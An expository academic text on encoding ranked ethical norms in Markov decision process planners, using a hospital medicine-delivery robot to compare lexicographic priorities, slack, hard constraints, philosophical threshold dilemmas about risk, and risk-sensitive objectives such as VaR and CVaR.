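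Kasenberg and colleagues note that weights alone could in principle have the same effect as priorities, if each graver norm weighed more than all the lesser ones combined. They prefer explicit priorities because these are easier to specify and clearly separate moral norms from preferences. A designer also may not know how many objects a building contains, in which case they cannot add up the weights of norms that apply to each object separately.

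Their rule for the weights works when the agent knows what each action will do, but it can fail when outcomes are uncertain. If lateness has a weight of 2, trespassing has a weight of 1, and each norm counts simply as kept or broken, a weight of 4 for collisions exceeds the other two combined. The expected penalty is then 2 for waiting, $0.001\times 4+1=1.004$ for the corridor and $0.004\times 4=0.016$ for the hall. The robot takes the hall, although under the ranking it should wait. For waiting to have the lowest penalty, the collision weight must exceed 1000, because the probability of a collision in the corridor is only 0.001.

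Other planners also rank temporal formulas, but compare the probabilities of satisfying them. Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2021) work with omega-regular objectives, the properties of infinite sequences that Rabin automata can recognise, which include every LTL formula. Shakerinava and colleagues report that this 2021 method turns a ranked list of such objectives into a form that an agent can learn from without a model of its environment. Li, Rahmani and Fu (2023) plan with prioritised preferences over temporal goals, but their approach needs a model, according to *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*.

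When an agent can break a norm repeatedly, ranking policies by their probability of satisfying it can give a different order from ranking them by expected violation cost. Suppose one policy has a 0.004 chance of causing a single collision and another has a 0.003 chance of causing a hundred. The second is more likely to satisfy "never hit a person", but it causes 0.3 collisions on average, while the first causes 0.004. Expected violation cost seems the better measure for collisions. For a task such as delivering the medicine once, probability is enough.

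### Allowing some slack

To make a ranking less rigid, a planner can keep policies that come close to the best on a higher norm, not only those that tie for it. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, define successive sets of policies with a tolerance at each stage. In terms of costs, with slack $\delta_i$ for rank $i$, the definition becomes

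$$\Pi_i=\Big\{\pi\in\Pi_{i-1}\;:\;C_i(\pi)-\min_{\pi'\in\Pi_{i-1}}C_i(\pi')\le\delta_i\Big\}$$

Suppose the medicine robot ranks A above B above C and has slack only on the expected number of collisions per delivery:

| Slack | Left after A | Left after B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Wait | Wait | Wait |
| 0.002 | Wait, Corridor | Corridor | Corridor |
| 0.005 | Wait, Corridor, Hall | Corridor, Hall | Hall |

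A slack of 0.002 lets the robot cause up to two more collisions per thousand deliveries than the safest policy would. Somebody still has to choose this number, but a safety officer can understand it without converting collisions into minutes.

Slack lets the robot accept extra collision risk, up to a fixed limit, for almost any gain, whereas with a weight, the risk it accepts depends on the size of the gain. With a slack of 0.005, the robot chooses the hall over the corridor, accepting three more collisions per thousand deliveries to avoid six minutes of trespassing each time, and it would do the same to avoid one second. With a weight of 1000 per collision, the extra risk in the hall counts as much as three minutes of trespassing, so the robot would switch to the corridor if the passage took less than three minutes.

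Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib (2015) introduced slack to this kind of planning in *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences*. Their example is a car that can drive itself on main roads but not on side streets. An attentive driver wants to arrive quickly, while a tired one wants to drive as little as possible, so the order of the two objectives depends on the state. The driver becomes tired with probability 0.1 as the trip goes on. They allowed ten seconds of slack in expected travel time so the car would favor roads where it could drive itself. On real street data from Boston, the planner chose a direct route for an attentive driver and a longer, self-driving route for a tired one.

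Ranking did not slow the planner down much. On a map of New York with 3,608 states, the planner with ranking took about 16,200 seconds on an ordinary processor, compared with 14,500 for a planner that used weights. On a graphics processor, the planner with ranking took about 530 seconds.

#### How slack adds up

Wray and colleagues apply slack locally, while pruning actions. In each state, they keep an action only if it falls short of the best by at most $\eta_i$, where

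$$\eta_i=(1-\gamma)\,\delta_i$$

In the worst case, the agent gives up the full $\eta_i$ at every step forever, and its total loss is $\eta_i+\gamma\eta_i+\gamma^2\eta_i+\dots=\eta_i/(1-\gamma)=\delta_i$. The factor $1-\gamma$ therefore keeps the agent within its allowance.

But most agents do not lose a little at every step. The medicine robot makes only one risky decision, its choice of route. With $\gamma=0.99$ and a total slack of 0.002, the local slack is 0.00002. Taking the corridor adds about 0.001 expected collisions, so the planner deletes that option and the robot waits, even though the added risk is well within the total slack. To keep the corridor, a designer would have to set the total slack to about 0.1, which is a hundred times the risk the corridor adds. Without the factor of $1-\gamma$, the robot may lose 0.002 at each decision, so a route with ten risky junctions can add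 0.02 expected collisions, ten times the total slack.

Miura, Wray and Zilberstein (2022), in *Heuristic Search for SSPs with Lexicographic Preferences over Multiple Costs*, accept this criticism of the earlier method. They say that local slack restricts the actions too much, and they cite a proof by Pineda, Wray and Zilberstein that the resulting policy can be arbitrarily worse than the optimal one. The alternative is to apply slack once, to the expected total from the initial state. The planner first finds the lowest possible cost for rank 1, $C_1^*$. It then solves a linear program for rank 2:

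$$\min_x\sum_{s,a}x_{s,a}\,c_2(s,a)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_{s,a}x_{s,a}\,c_1(s,a)\le C_1^*+\delta_1$$

Here $x_{s,a}$ is the expected number of times the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, and $c_i(s,a)$ is the rank-$i$ cost of doing so. Further constraints keep these numbers consistent with the transition probabilities. For rank 3, the planner adds a limit on the rank-2 cost, and so on. Miura and colleagues' own contribution is a search method that solves this series of problems without examining every state.

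The robot can now use all its slack on one decision, but the best policy may involve choosing at random. Miura and colleagues give an example with two paths to a goal. One costs 0 on the first objective and 1 on the second, and the other costs 1 and 0. With a slack of 0.3 on the first objective, an agent that must always take the same path has to take the one that costs 1 on the second. An agent that takes the other path with probability 0.3 reduces its expected cost on the second objective to 0.7.

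The medicine robot with a slack of 0.002 is in the same position. If it takes the corridor on two deliveries out of three and the hall on the third, its expected collisions are exactly

$$\tfrac{2}{3}\times 0.001+\tfrac{1}{3}\times 0.004=0.002$$

This policy is never late and averages four minutes in the corridor instead of six, so it beats always taking the corridor. The table's answer for a slack of 0.002 is therefore correct only for a robot that has to settle on one route. A hospital may well require that, since a random choice is a poor explanation to give someone who was hit in the corridor. Miura and colleagues also think that deterministic policies can be useful when people need to interpret them, but finding the best one is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in every case.

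A single allowance from the start also fails to cap the total slack if the robot replans on the way, because each new plan treats the current state as the initial one and grants the slack again. A robot that replans at ten junctions, with a slack of 0.002 each time, can add 0.02 expected collisions, just as it could with local slack that was too generous. To prevent this, the planner would have to deduct the slack the robot has already used.

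### Hard limits

Slack starts from the best value the agent can achieve. But a fixed limit, such as the earlier requirement to avoid collisions with probability at least 0.999, may be impossible for the agent to meet.

Suppose a hospital allows at most 0.0005 expected collisions per delivery and at most 2 minutes of expected lateness. Waiting exceeds the lateness limit, and both the corridor and the hall exceed the collision limit. Mixing the options also fails, because keeping the average delay to 2 minutes would require the robot to leave at once on at least 60% of deliveries, which means at least 0.0006 expected collisions per delivery even if it always used the corridor. No policy meets both limits, so a hard ethical constraint does not resolve a norm conflict, because it gives the agent no guidance in the cases where it needs it.

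Miura and colleagues count this as an advantage of ranking. They prove that some optimal policy is certain to reach the goal if at least one policy is certain to reach it and every policy that might fail to reach it has an infinite cost on the top objective. The second condition is natural when the top objective is travel time. It fails when the top norm is a prohibition, such as one against hitting people, because a robot can avoid an infinite cost by staying in its dock. If the top norm is A, something lower in the ranking, such as the growing cost of lateness, has to make the robot leave.

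When the set of policies is empty, the designer at least learns that the limits are incompatible before anyone switches the robot on. A ranked planner, by contrast, always returns a policy, even if the best possible result on the top norm is terrible. It would be sensible to inspect $C_1^*$ as well as the policy, and to leave the robot off if that value is too high.

When a limit of zero is achievable, constraints and rankings can produce the same behavior. Shakerinava and colleagues compare the methods on an agent that wants a short path past an unsafe region, where the risk is the part of the path inside the region. If risk is ranked first or constrained to zero, the agent goes all the way around. If risk is only penalized, or the constraint allows a little, the agent can cut through part of the region. Constraints and rankings can also be combined. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective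 Reinforcement Learning* (2024) ranks the objectives and sets a threshold for each one except the last.

### Whether one reward can express a ranking

If a sufficiently large weight always gave the same result as a ranking, designers could keep their ordinary planners and simply write bigger numbers. In one known, finite MDP, this does work for finding the best policy. With discounting, the planner only has to consider policies that assign one action to each product state, and there are finitely many of these. Let $g$ be the smallest amount by which any of them falls short of the best on the top norm, leaving out those that tie. Let $M$ be the largest difference between any two of them in total lower-ranked cost. The top norm then decides whenever its weight satisfies

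$$w>\frac{M}{g}$$

For the medicine robot with norm A on top, $g$ is 0.001 collisions. The penalties from the other norms are 10, 6 and 0 for the three options, so $M=10$ and any weight above 10,000 is enough. (The exact threshold is the earlier figure of 4000.) With more ranks, the designer repeats the calculation from the lowest rank up. *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* describes an algorithm that computes suitable weights from a ranking.

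The weight needed depends on the building. If better sensors reduced the corridor's chance of a collision from 0.001 to 0.00001, the robot would wait only if the weight exceeded 400,000. For any weight, one can describe a hospital where it fails to reproduce the ranking. Shakerinava and colleagues similarly develop their theory for rewards that a designer specifies independently of the environment, and they grant that a simpler, scalar reward may suffice when the environment is known and fixed.

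This limited equivalence fails when the ranking allows slack or changes between states. Suppose a robot must choose among three routes with 0, 0.002 and 0.004 expected collisions and lateness penalties of 10, 8 and 0. With a slack of 0.002 expected collisions, it takes the middle route. No weight $w$ on collisions leads to that choice, because the middle route beats the safest only if $w$ is below 1000 and beats the fastest only if $w$ is above 4000. Wray and colleagues prove that weights cannot reproduce some of their policies even without slack, but their example reverses the ranking of the two objectives in some states, so it does not contradict the result for a single fixed ranking.

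Finding the best policy is also less than expressing the whole ranking, which says of any two policies which is worse. Expected utility theory explains what a single number can express here. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that four axioms about preferences between gambles are together equivalent to maximising the expected value of one number. The axiom that matters for rankings is continuity. If $p$ is at least as good as $q$, and $q$ at least as good as $r$, then some gamble between $p$ and $r$ has to be exactly as good as $q$:

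$$p\succsim q\succsim r\;\Rightarrow\;\text{for some }\alpha\in[0,1],\quad \alpha p+(1-\alpha)r\approx q$$

Let $p$ be a delivery on time, $q$ one that is five minutes late and $r$ a collision. Someone who ranks the norm against collisions strictly above the norm against lateness prefers $q$ to every gamble between $p$ and $r$ that includes a chance of $r$, but prefers $p$ to $q$ when that chance is zero, so no value of $\alpha$ makes the gamble as good as $q$. Melvin Hausner proved in 1954 that preferences which satisfy the other three axioms can be represented by lists of numbers compared in lexicographic order. Shakerinava and colleagues extend his theorem to sequences of events in an MDP. They show that two numbers are enough when one kind of outcome is infinitely bad and preferences among all the others are continuous. In that special case the bad outcome ends the process, which suits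 a catastrophe better than a collision, because the robot still has norms to follow after a collision.

Because the axioms concern gambles, the difference appears even in a fixed MDP once policies can randomize. Suppose the medicine robot could also wait five hours, with a lateness penalty of 600, or follow a random policy that takes the hall with probability 0.01 and otherwise waits five minutes. The ranking puts the five-hour wait ahead of the random policy because waiting carries no risk of a collision. With a weight of 10,000 per collision, the random policy has an expected penalty of $0.99\times 10+0.01\times 40=10.3$, so it ranks far ahead under the reward, although the same reward correctly identifies the five-minute wait as the best policy. A weight above about 15 million would put the five-hour wait ahead of this random policy, but under any finite weight, a policy that takes the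 hall with a small enough probability would still rank above the five-hour wait.

This is harmless if the robot always follows the best policy. It can matter for a planner that stops early, or for a learner that has found only some of the good policies, because both must choose among imperfect options. Even a perfectly represented ranking may not be what people want. Shakerinava and colleagues concede that lexicographic objectives are appropriate only where nobody would trade one objective for another, and that such cases may be less common in practice.

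## When a small chance of a grave violation outweighs everything else

With norm A ranked strictly on top, the medicine robot waits five minutes rather than accept the corridor's 0.001 chance of a collision. It would also wait five hours or five weeks, because no delay can outweigh that chance under this ranking.

In practice, every option may carry some risk. Suppose the robot has to use the corridor at some point, and the chance of a collision there is 0.001 at noon, 0.00001 at midnight and 0.000009 at three in the morning. Under a strict ranking, the robot holds the medicine until three, because waiting the extra three hours after midnight prevents one collision per million deliveries. Norms B and C then have no influence on what it does.

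Ranking expected costs works better than giving the gravest violation an infinite weight. Martin Smith (2025), in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, imagines a doctor who must treat a fatal disease with one of three medicines, which have chances of 0.2, 0.01 and 0.00000001 of killing the patient. If a death has infinite cost, any chance of death has infinite expected cost, so the three medicines tie. If deaths rank first instead, the doctor compares the chances and picks the safest medicine. The ranking gives a stranger answer when taking a tiny risk of death would prevent a minor harm. A short drive to buy painkillers for a friend carries a minute chance of a fatal accident, so a driver who ranks lives strictly above headaches has to stay at home, however many friends have headaches.

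### The dilemma about thresholds

Moral philosophers developed this objection against absolutism, the view that some acts are wrong however much good they would do. Frank Jackson and Michael Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, asked how an absolutist should treat an act that only might be of a forbidden kind. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, extended the problem to every theory on which one consideration outranks any quantity of another. If $p$ is the probability that an act breaks the top norm, there seem to be three possible answers:

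1. Any $p$ above zero rules the act out. But almost any act has some chance of breaking almost any norm. Someone may have made a promise years ago and forgotten it, and whatever they do today might break it. If promises are absolute, everything they could do is wrong. A strict ranking is milder, since it still recommends the act with the lowest $p$, but $p$ decides everything.
2. Only $p=1$ rules the act out. Since almost nothing is certain, the norm almost never applies.
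3. Any $p$ above some threshold $t$ rules the act out, and below $t$ a large enough benefit can justify it. The slack of 0.002 that let the medicine robot use the corridor works as a threshold of this kind.

A threshold can give conflicting advice about the same acts taken singly and together. Tarsney's *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists* restates an example from Jackson and Smith. Two skiers are about to set off separate avalanches, each of which will kill ten people, and a marksman can stop a skier only by shooting him dead. The marksman believes that he may kill a deliberate attacker but never an innocent person, and he cannot tell whether the skiers know what they are doing. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the threshold $t$ is 0.05 and each skier has an independent 0.04 chance of being innocent. Under the threshold, the marksman may shoot either skier but not both, because the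 chance of killing at least one innocent person would then be $1-0.96^2=0.0784$.

Huemer thinks this violates a principle that is hard to give up. If it is right to do one thing whether or not one does another, and right to do the other whether or not one does the first, then it is right to do both. The principle does not cover acts that are right only on their own. For example, a bomb disposal officer may be able to defuse a bomb by cutting either the red wire or the blue one, but cutting both sets it off, so cutting the red wire is right only if she leaves the blue one alone. Unlike the wire cuts, the two shots are independent of each other.

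The same thing happens in reverse when the top norm is a goal. Suppose creating a masterpiece outranks any relief of poverty, and a donor has \$20,000 and knows two artists who each need \$10,000. If each artist has a chance just under $t$ of producing a masterpiece, funding either one alone is a mistake, because the money would do more good among the poor. But if the donor funds both, the chance of at least one masterpiece exceeds $t$, and the two gifts become the best use of the money.

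A robot faces such choices far more than twice. Suppose it may take any route on which the chance of a collision is at most 0.002. The corridor passes this test on every delivery. If the deliveries are independent, the chance of at least one collision in $n$ of them is $1-0.999^n$:

| Deliveries through the corridor | Expected collisions | Chance of at least one collision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
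| 3 | 0.003 | 0.3% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 500 | 0.5 | 39% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 63% |

The total risk passes 0.002 on the third delivery. A hospital that chose this limit because it considered any higher risk unacceptable has accepted a 39% chance of a violation over 500 deliveries without deciding to.

Thresholds also look arbitrary, since it is hard to see why a 0.27 chance of breaking a promise should be fine and a 0.28 chance forbidden. Tarsney derives a threshold from stochastic dominance, where one option dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some level. Suppose keeping a promise ranks above anything that involves no promise, and breaking one ranks below. A man cannot remember whether he promised to help paint a friend's house, and he would rather go to a game. If the chance that he promised is 0.5 or more, painting dominates.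 At 0.49 it does not, because painting has only a 0.49 chance of being at least as good as a game he is free to attend, while going to the game has a 0.51 chance. A limit of one half would be useless for collisions. Tarsney offers it only as a minimum, and agrees that a judge should not disregard a 0.49 chance of punishing an innocent person.

### Limits on whole policies

The most direct reply is to apply the limit to the total risk of everything the agent does. Huemer attributes a similar view to Patrick Hawley. On this view, once the marksman has shot one skier, shooting the other is wrong because it takes his total risk over the limit. An MDP planner suits this reply well because it already evaluates whole policies and can search for the best one within a limit (a chance constraint).

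Suppose the hospital allows a 0.2 chance of any collision over 500 deliveries. As long as nobody gets hit, the robot may use the corridor 223 times, since $0.999^{223}\approx 0.8$. It has to wait on the other 277 deliveries, which delays the medicine by a total of 23 hours. The robot can save the corridor for the deliveries where delay matters most, which it would have no reason to do if the limit applied to each delivery separately.

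But like the formula for norm A, this limit no longer restrains the robot after one collision. A limit on the expected number of collisions avoids this problem, and a limit of 0.2 would allow 200 trips through the corridor.

The limit also needs a period. A robot that uses the corridor forever will eventually hit someone with probability 1, so any limit below 1 on the risk over its whole future rules out regular use. If the limit covers a year, a robot that has used up its allowance by December makes a patient wait, although a newer robot, or the same robot in January, would set out at once. Tarsney finds it implausible that one agent may take a risk that another may not, only because the second has used more of a lifetime "moral risk budget". This seems less troubling for a hospital that rations its robots' risks than for a person deciding whether to save someone, but the patient who waits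 still has a fair complaint. The MDP does not determine whether the right period is a shift, a year or the robot's working life.

Huemer's main objection is that small risks add up over many acts. Suppose there is an absolute ban on punishing the innocent, with a probability threshold $t$, and courts convict only if the chance of innocence is below a thousandth of $t$. With $t=0.05$, that is 1 in 20,000. A million convictions at that level of doubt would still punish about 50 innocent people, so the chance of punishing at least one is practically 1. Applying the threshold to the whole policy would therefore prohibit almost any criminal justice system in a large country. If the country instead set a much higher limit by asking how many wrongful convictions a working system is worth, it would be weighing wrongful convictions against the system's benefits, which the absolute ban was supposed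 to prevent.

It is equally unclear whose acts should count. If the limit includes convictions by other juries, each jury needs stronger proof than the last. If it includes only a jury's own convictions, one jury may convict at 95% certainty, while another that has already convicted someone with a 4% chance of innocence needs 99%.

If twenty robots are each allowed a 0.2 chance of causing a collision, the chance of at least one collision can reach almost 0.99. A single planner could control all twenty under a shared limit, but the number of joint states grows exponentially with the number of robots. The hospital could instead divide an allowance of 0.2 expected collisions equally among the robots in advance. Each robot would then get ten trips through the corridor in 500 deliveries, even if some never needed theirs. If the robots have different owners, somebody has to decide how to divide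 the allowance, and neither Huemer nor Tarsney offers a rule for that.

### How finely to divide acts and outcomes

Tarsney prefers to judge each choice separately and to set no further limit on combinations of choices. He argues that absolutists already think this way, since they hold that one may not lie now even to avoid telling five lies later. On this view, the marksman may shoot both skiers. But it is hard to decide what counts as one choice. If a single bullet could kill both skiers, Tarsney still counts two choices, provided that the marksman could have shot the skiers separately. If he could not, there is only one choice, with a 0.0784 chance of killing an innocent person, and he must not fire. Whether the same shot is right or wrong thus depends on whether he could have fired separate shots instead, which Tarsney admits is very counterintuitive.

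A planner can apply a limit to each action, much as it applies local slack, but the designer decides what counts as an action. If crossing the busy hall is one action with a 0.004 chance of a collision, a limit of 0.002 rules it out. If the designer models the same crossing as four shorter actions with a 0.001 chance each, every action is within the limit and the robot drives through the hall.

Another way to rescue a ranking is to ignore very improbable outcomes. Lee-Stronach (2017), in *Moral priorities under risk*, argues that theories with strict priorities can then give satisfactory guidance, and the driver may go to the pharmacy. Martin Smith shows that the result depends on how one divides the outcomes. Suppose one may ignore any outcome less likely than 1 in 5 million, and a friend gets one painkiller from a pile of 10 million, ten of which are poisoned. If giving the friend poison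 is a single outcome, its probability is 1 in a million, so it counts. If each poisoned pill is a separate outcome, each has a probability of 1 in 10 million, so one may ignore all ten. Dividing the harmless outcomes just as finely means ignoring them too, which leaves no outcomes to calculate with. A planner that ignored improbable runs would have the same problem, since any particular run in a detailed model is extremely improbable.

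Lee-Stronach proposes deciding which outcomes to ignore by comparing each one's probability with that of the most likely outcome, so at least one outcome always remains. But dividing the outcomes more finely can still change the answer. Martin Smith therefore suggests ignoring outcomes that are abnormal, meaning they would need a special explanation. The abnormality of "X or Y" is the lower of the abnormalities of X and Y, so dividing a risk into smaller ones can't make it disappear. Picking a poisoned pill at random from the pile needs no special explanation, so that risk always counts.

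For the medicine robot, a collision in a busy hall might need no special explanation, while one in a nearly empty corridor might need to be explained by a failed sensor. The robot could then ignore the corridor's risk, so waiting and taking the corridor would tie on norm A, and the robot would take the corridor because it is faster. But by the same rule, a collision on at least one of 500 trips is no more abnormal than a collision on a single trip, so the robot could also ignore a 39% chance of a collision over those 500 trips. Smith himself calls it troubling that a highly probable outcome could be ignored. A designer would also have to supply the degrees of abnormality, because an MDP contains only probabilities.

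### Counting the risk to each person

*Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty, a reply to Jackson and Smith* (Aboodi, Borer and Enoch, 2008) defends thresholds by basing the prohibition on what each individual is entitled to object to. On Huemer's reading, the threshold then applies to the risk that any one person bears. Each skier has a 0.04 chance of being an innocent victim, which is under the threshold, so the marksman may shoot both.

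Over 500 trips through the corridor, the medicine robot causes 0.5 collisions on average. If this risk falls equally on a thousand people, each bears 0.0005 expected collisions, well below a limit of 0.002. But a porter who works in the corridor and would be the victim of one collision in ten bears 0.05, which is above the limit, so the robot would have to go another way. Huemer makes the general point that separate acts can add up to too much risk for one person. A planner can enforce such limits by adding a cost and a constraint for each person to its linear program. This requires knowing who is likely to be where, which a hospital might know for its staff but not for its visitors.

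Huemer's stronger counterexample involves a soldier who can end a just war in three ways. He can shoot the enemy leader's brother, who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent non-combatant. He can bomb a building with 500 people inside. There is a 10% chance that all of them are innocent; otherwise, all are combatants. Or he can let a computer choose one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million innocent people. If the limit on risk is 10% per person, the soldier may not shoot the brother, but he may destroy a city, because each inhabitant of the ten cities faces only a 10% risk.

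Adding a limit on the total number of victims would save the cities, but it would still forbid shooting the brother, even though doing so kills only about 0.1 innocent people on average. The example also shows a danger with planners that can randomise, since they could keep each person's risk under the limit by spreading dangerous trips across more wards, even if more people got hit in total.

### Norms about the agent's own choices

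An agent can be more certain of its own choices than of their results. Some absolutists therefore rely on the doctrine of double effect, which forbids intentional harm to innocent people but sometimes allows harm as a foreseen side effect. A pilot who bombs a military target may be certain that he does not intend to kill civilians, even though he cannot be certain that none will die.

A comparable norm for the medicine robot would be "never drive on when the sensor reports a person ahead". If the brakes and controls are reliable, many policies satisfy this norm with probability 1. These policies tie at the top of the ranking, so norms B and C can affect the choice between them. Designers can use this approach with an ordinary ranked planner.

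Huemer objects that the uncertainty returns elsewhere. Someone may be certain that he intends to harm a particular person without being certain that the person is innocent, so he still needs to know what probability of innocence is too high. For the robot, a similar threshold is built into the sensor, because somebody had to choose how strong the evidence of a person must be before the sensor reports one.

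### Finite weights

Huemer's own solution is to give up strict priority. If a violation that is sure to happen has a finite weight $W$, the same violation with probability $p$ has a weight of $pW$. A planner that minimises expected weighted cost already works this way.

The conflict between single acts and combinations then disappears, because expected costs add up. With the original weights, taking the corridor has an expected cost of 7 per delivery, and waiting has a cost of 10. Over 500 deliveries, the totals are 3,500 and 5,000, so the option that is better for one delivery is also better for all 500. The chance of a collision is still 39%, but the weights already account for it.

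A designer who uses finite weights has to accept that enough minor violations can justify a grave one. Under the original weights, the robot should take an action that is certain to knock someone down if it prevents more than 500 minutes of lateness. A higher weight on knocking people down raises this threshold but doesn't remove it. Tarsney thinks that finite weights give up most of what was distinctive about this kind of ethics. Huemer replies that the weights can be so high that only extreme circumstances outweigh them, and he doubts that there is evidence for anything more absolute.

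Tarsney also describes a chain of cases that makes a middle position hard to find. Suppose a person may take a 0.01 risk of killing someone innocent in order to save ten others. Then a thousand people may each take such a risk in different places, although the chance that at least one innocent person dies is about 0.99996. If they may, one person may do it a thousand times in her life, or all at once with a thousand buttons, or with one button that has the same effect. It is hard to see why this would become wrong if she has only the one button, if the risks are linked so that exactly ten innocent people die, or if she knows their names. But with those changes, she is killing ten innocent people for certain to save 10,000.

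A planner that uses expected costs cannot distinguish the thousand risks from the ten certain deaths, since both kill ten people on average and save 10,000. If avoiding killing takes strict priority over preventing deaths, the agent must refuse even the first 0.01 risk of killing someone. With finite weights, it may kill the ten if saving 10,000 lives has enough weight. Tarsney, who wants to keep a threshold, thinks the least implausible place to stop is where the thousand separate choices are combined into one.

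## Objectives that attend to the worst outcomes

The medicine robot's expected cost is 4 whether it takes the hall, with a 0.004 chance of a collision, or arrives two minutes late for certain. Over a thousand deliveries, the lateness adds up to 33 hours, which many people would consider less bad than four collisions. Each trip through the hall actually costs either 0 or 1000, never 4. *Robust Probabilistic Model Checking with Continuous Reward Domains* (2025) warns more generally that an average can represent a system poorly if the system's results are lopsided or cluster around several values.

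Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz (2023), in *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria*, compare a lottery that pays 1000 with probability 0.05 to one that always pays 50. Both pay 50 on average, but most people prefer the certain 50. A designer who wants a robot to be similarly cautious about norm violations can replace the expected cost with an objective that gives bad outcomes more weight. Most such objectives come from finance and operations research, where the bad outcome is a loss of money.

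### Five ways to penalise risk

Let $Z$ be the total weighted violation cost of a run, and let $(x)^+$ be $x$ if $x$ is positive and 0 otherwise. The planner chooses the policy with the lowest value of one of these objectives:

| Objective | Formula |
|---|---|
| Variance penalty | $\mathbb{E}[Z]+\lambda\,\mathrm{Var}(Z)$ |
| Exponential (entropic) cost | $\frac{1}{\theta}\ln\mathbb{E}[e^{\theta Z}]$ |
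| Chance constraint | $\mathbb{E}[Z]$, subject to $P(Z>c)\le\delta$ |
| Value at risk (VaR) | $\mathrm{VaR}_a(Z)=\min\{z: P(Z\le z)\ge 1-a\}$ |
| Conditional value at risk (CVaR) | $\mathrm{CVaR}_a(Z)=\min_\eta\big\{\eta+\frac{1}{a}\mathbb{E}[(Z-\eta)^+]\big\}$ |

The variance is 3984 for the hall, 999 for the corridor and 0 for waiting. The robot therefore takes the hall if $\lambda$ is below about 0.001, waits if it is above about 0.003, and takes the corridor in between. But variance includes deviations for outcomes that are better than expected as well as worse. With $\lambda=0.0025$, a certain collision scores 1000 and an even chance of a collision scores $500+0.0025\times 250{,}000=1125$, so the robot prefers the certain collision.

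Exponential cost avoids this absurdity, because an option that is never worse than another never scores worse. For small $\theta$, it is close to the expected cost plus $\theta/2$ times the variance. It takes every outcome into account, but $\theta$ is hard to interpret, and small changes in it matter a great deal:

| $\theta$ | Hall | Corridor | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 6.8 | 7.7 | 10 |
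| 0.002 | 12.6 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.003 | 24.5 | 12.3 | 10 |

The choice also depends on the unit of cost. At $\theta=0.001$, doubling the weights of all three norms moves the robot from the hall to the corridor, although it makes no difference to a planner that minimises expected cost.

A chance constraint ignores how far a run exceeds the limit $c$. If $c$ is 100 and a single collision exceeds it, ten collisions count the same as one. The constraint also ignores any risk smaller than $\delta$, which causes the dilemma about thresholds.

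VaR is the highest cost that remains after setting aside the worst fraction $a$ of runs. With $a=0.05$, it is 0 for the hall, 6 for the corridor and 10 for waiting, so the robot takes the hall. It would do so even if a collision had a weight of a million, because VaR leaves out the worst 5% of runs, which include all the collisions. Křetínský and Meggendorfer (2018) repeat an earlier description of VaR as "seductive, but dangerous" in *Conditional Value-at-Risk for Reachability and Mean Payoff in Markov Decision Processes*.

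CVaR is the average cost over the worst fraction $a$ of runs, which VaR excludes. One common definition, the average of all costs at or above VaR, fails when many runs have the same cost. The hall's VaR is 0 and every run costs at least 0, so this definition includes every run and gives 4 again, the ordinary average. Křetínský and Meggendorfer correct it by counting only enough of the tied runs to make up the fraction $a$. The worst tenth of trips through the hall is then the 0.4% with a collision and another 9.6% without one, and the average cost is $0.004\times 1000/0.1=40$.

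### How caution changes the least bad violation

For any $a$ of at least 0.004, the hall's CVaR is $4/a$, the corridor's is $6+1/a$ and waiting's is 10:

| Worst fraction $a$ | Hall | Corridor | Wait | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 7 | 10 | Hall |
| 0.4 | 10 | 8.5 | 10 | Corridor |
| 0.1 | 40 | 16 | 10 | Wait |

The hall is best when $a$ is above 0.5, the corridor when it is between 0.25 and 0.5, and waiting when it is below 0.25. The norms, weights and probabilities are the same throughout.

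In this example, lowering $a$ has the same effect as raising the weight of a collision from 1000 to $1000/a$. The choice changes at $a=0.5$ and $a=0.25$, which correspond to the weights of 2000 and 4000 where it changed under expected cost. A designer who wants more caution could raise the weight instead, but that would also add weight to harm that is certain, which CVaR doesn't do. A certain collision costs 1000 at every $a$, while a collision with probability 0.1 costs 100 at $a=1$ and 1000 at $a=0.1$. At $a=0.1$, the robot is therefore indifferent between a one-in-ten chance of hitting someone and certainly hitting them, which is hard to defend as caution.

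CVaR also leaves out all outcomes outside the worst fraction. With $a=0.004$, a robot that uses the hall and is otherwise punctual has the same CVaR as one that has as many collisions and is an hour late on all its other trips. Rigter, Duckworth and colleagues (2021), in *Planning for Risk-Aversion and Expected Value in MDPs*, therefore minimise CVaR and then choose the policy with the lowest expected cost among those that tie. Their agent starts cautiously and can take more risks once its run can no longer end up among the worst. They report lower expected costs in all four test domains, one of which simulates journey times with data from real traffic sensors.

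The designer also has to decide what counts as one run. In the table, each delivery is one run. If $Z$ is the total over 500 deliveries by the same route, with independent collisions, CVaR at $a=0.1$ is about 4,740 for the hall, 5,060 for the corridor and 5,000 for waiting. The robot that waited now takes the hall because good and bad luck partly cancel out over many trips, though this does not reduce the harm to the people it hits.

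### Cost so far and the next decision

Suppose the robot makes two deliveries and minimises the CVaR of their total cost at $a=0.4$. The best policy starts with the corridor and takes it again if nobody gets hurt. If the robot hits someone on the first delivery, it makes the second through the hall, where a collision is four times as likely.

The formula for CVaR explains this. Here the best value of $\eta$ is 12, the cost of two trips through the corridor without a collision. The planner minimises the expected cost above 12, multiplied by $1/0.4$. After a collision the total is already far above 12, so every further point adds to the excess, and the planner minimises the ordinary expected cost of what remains. It therefore chooses the hall, with an expected cost of 4, over the corridor, with 7. Under this objective it is optimal for the robot to become less careful after injuring someone,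 which few hospitals would want.

The plan is also inconsistent over time. If the robot replanned after the collision with the same $a$, it would compare 8.5 for the corridor with 10 for the hall and take the corridor. The designer has to decide whether the robot should follow the plan that was best at the start or the one that is best now. Exponential cost without discounting avoids this problem because the cost so far multiplies $\mathbb{E}[e^{\theta Z}]$ by the same factor for every option, so it cannot affect the choice.

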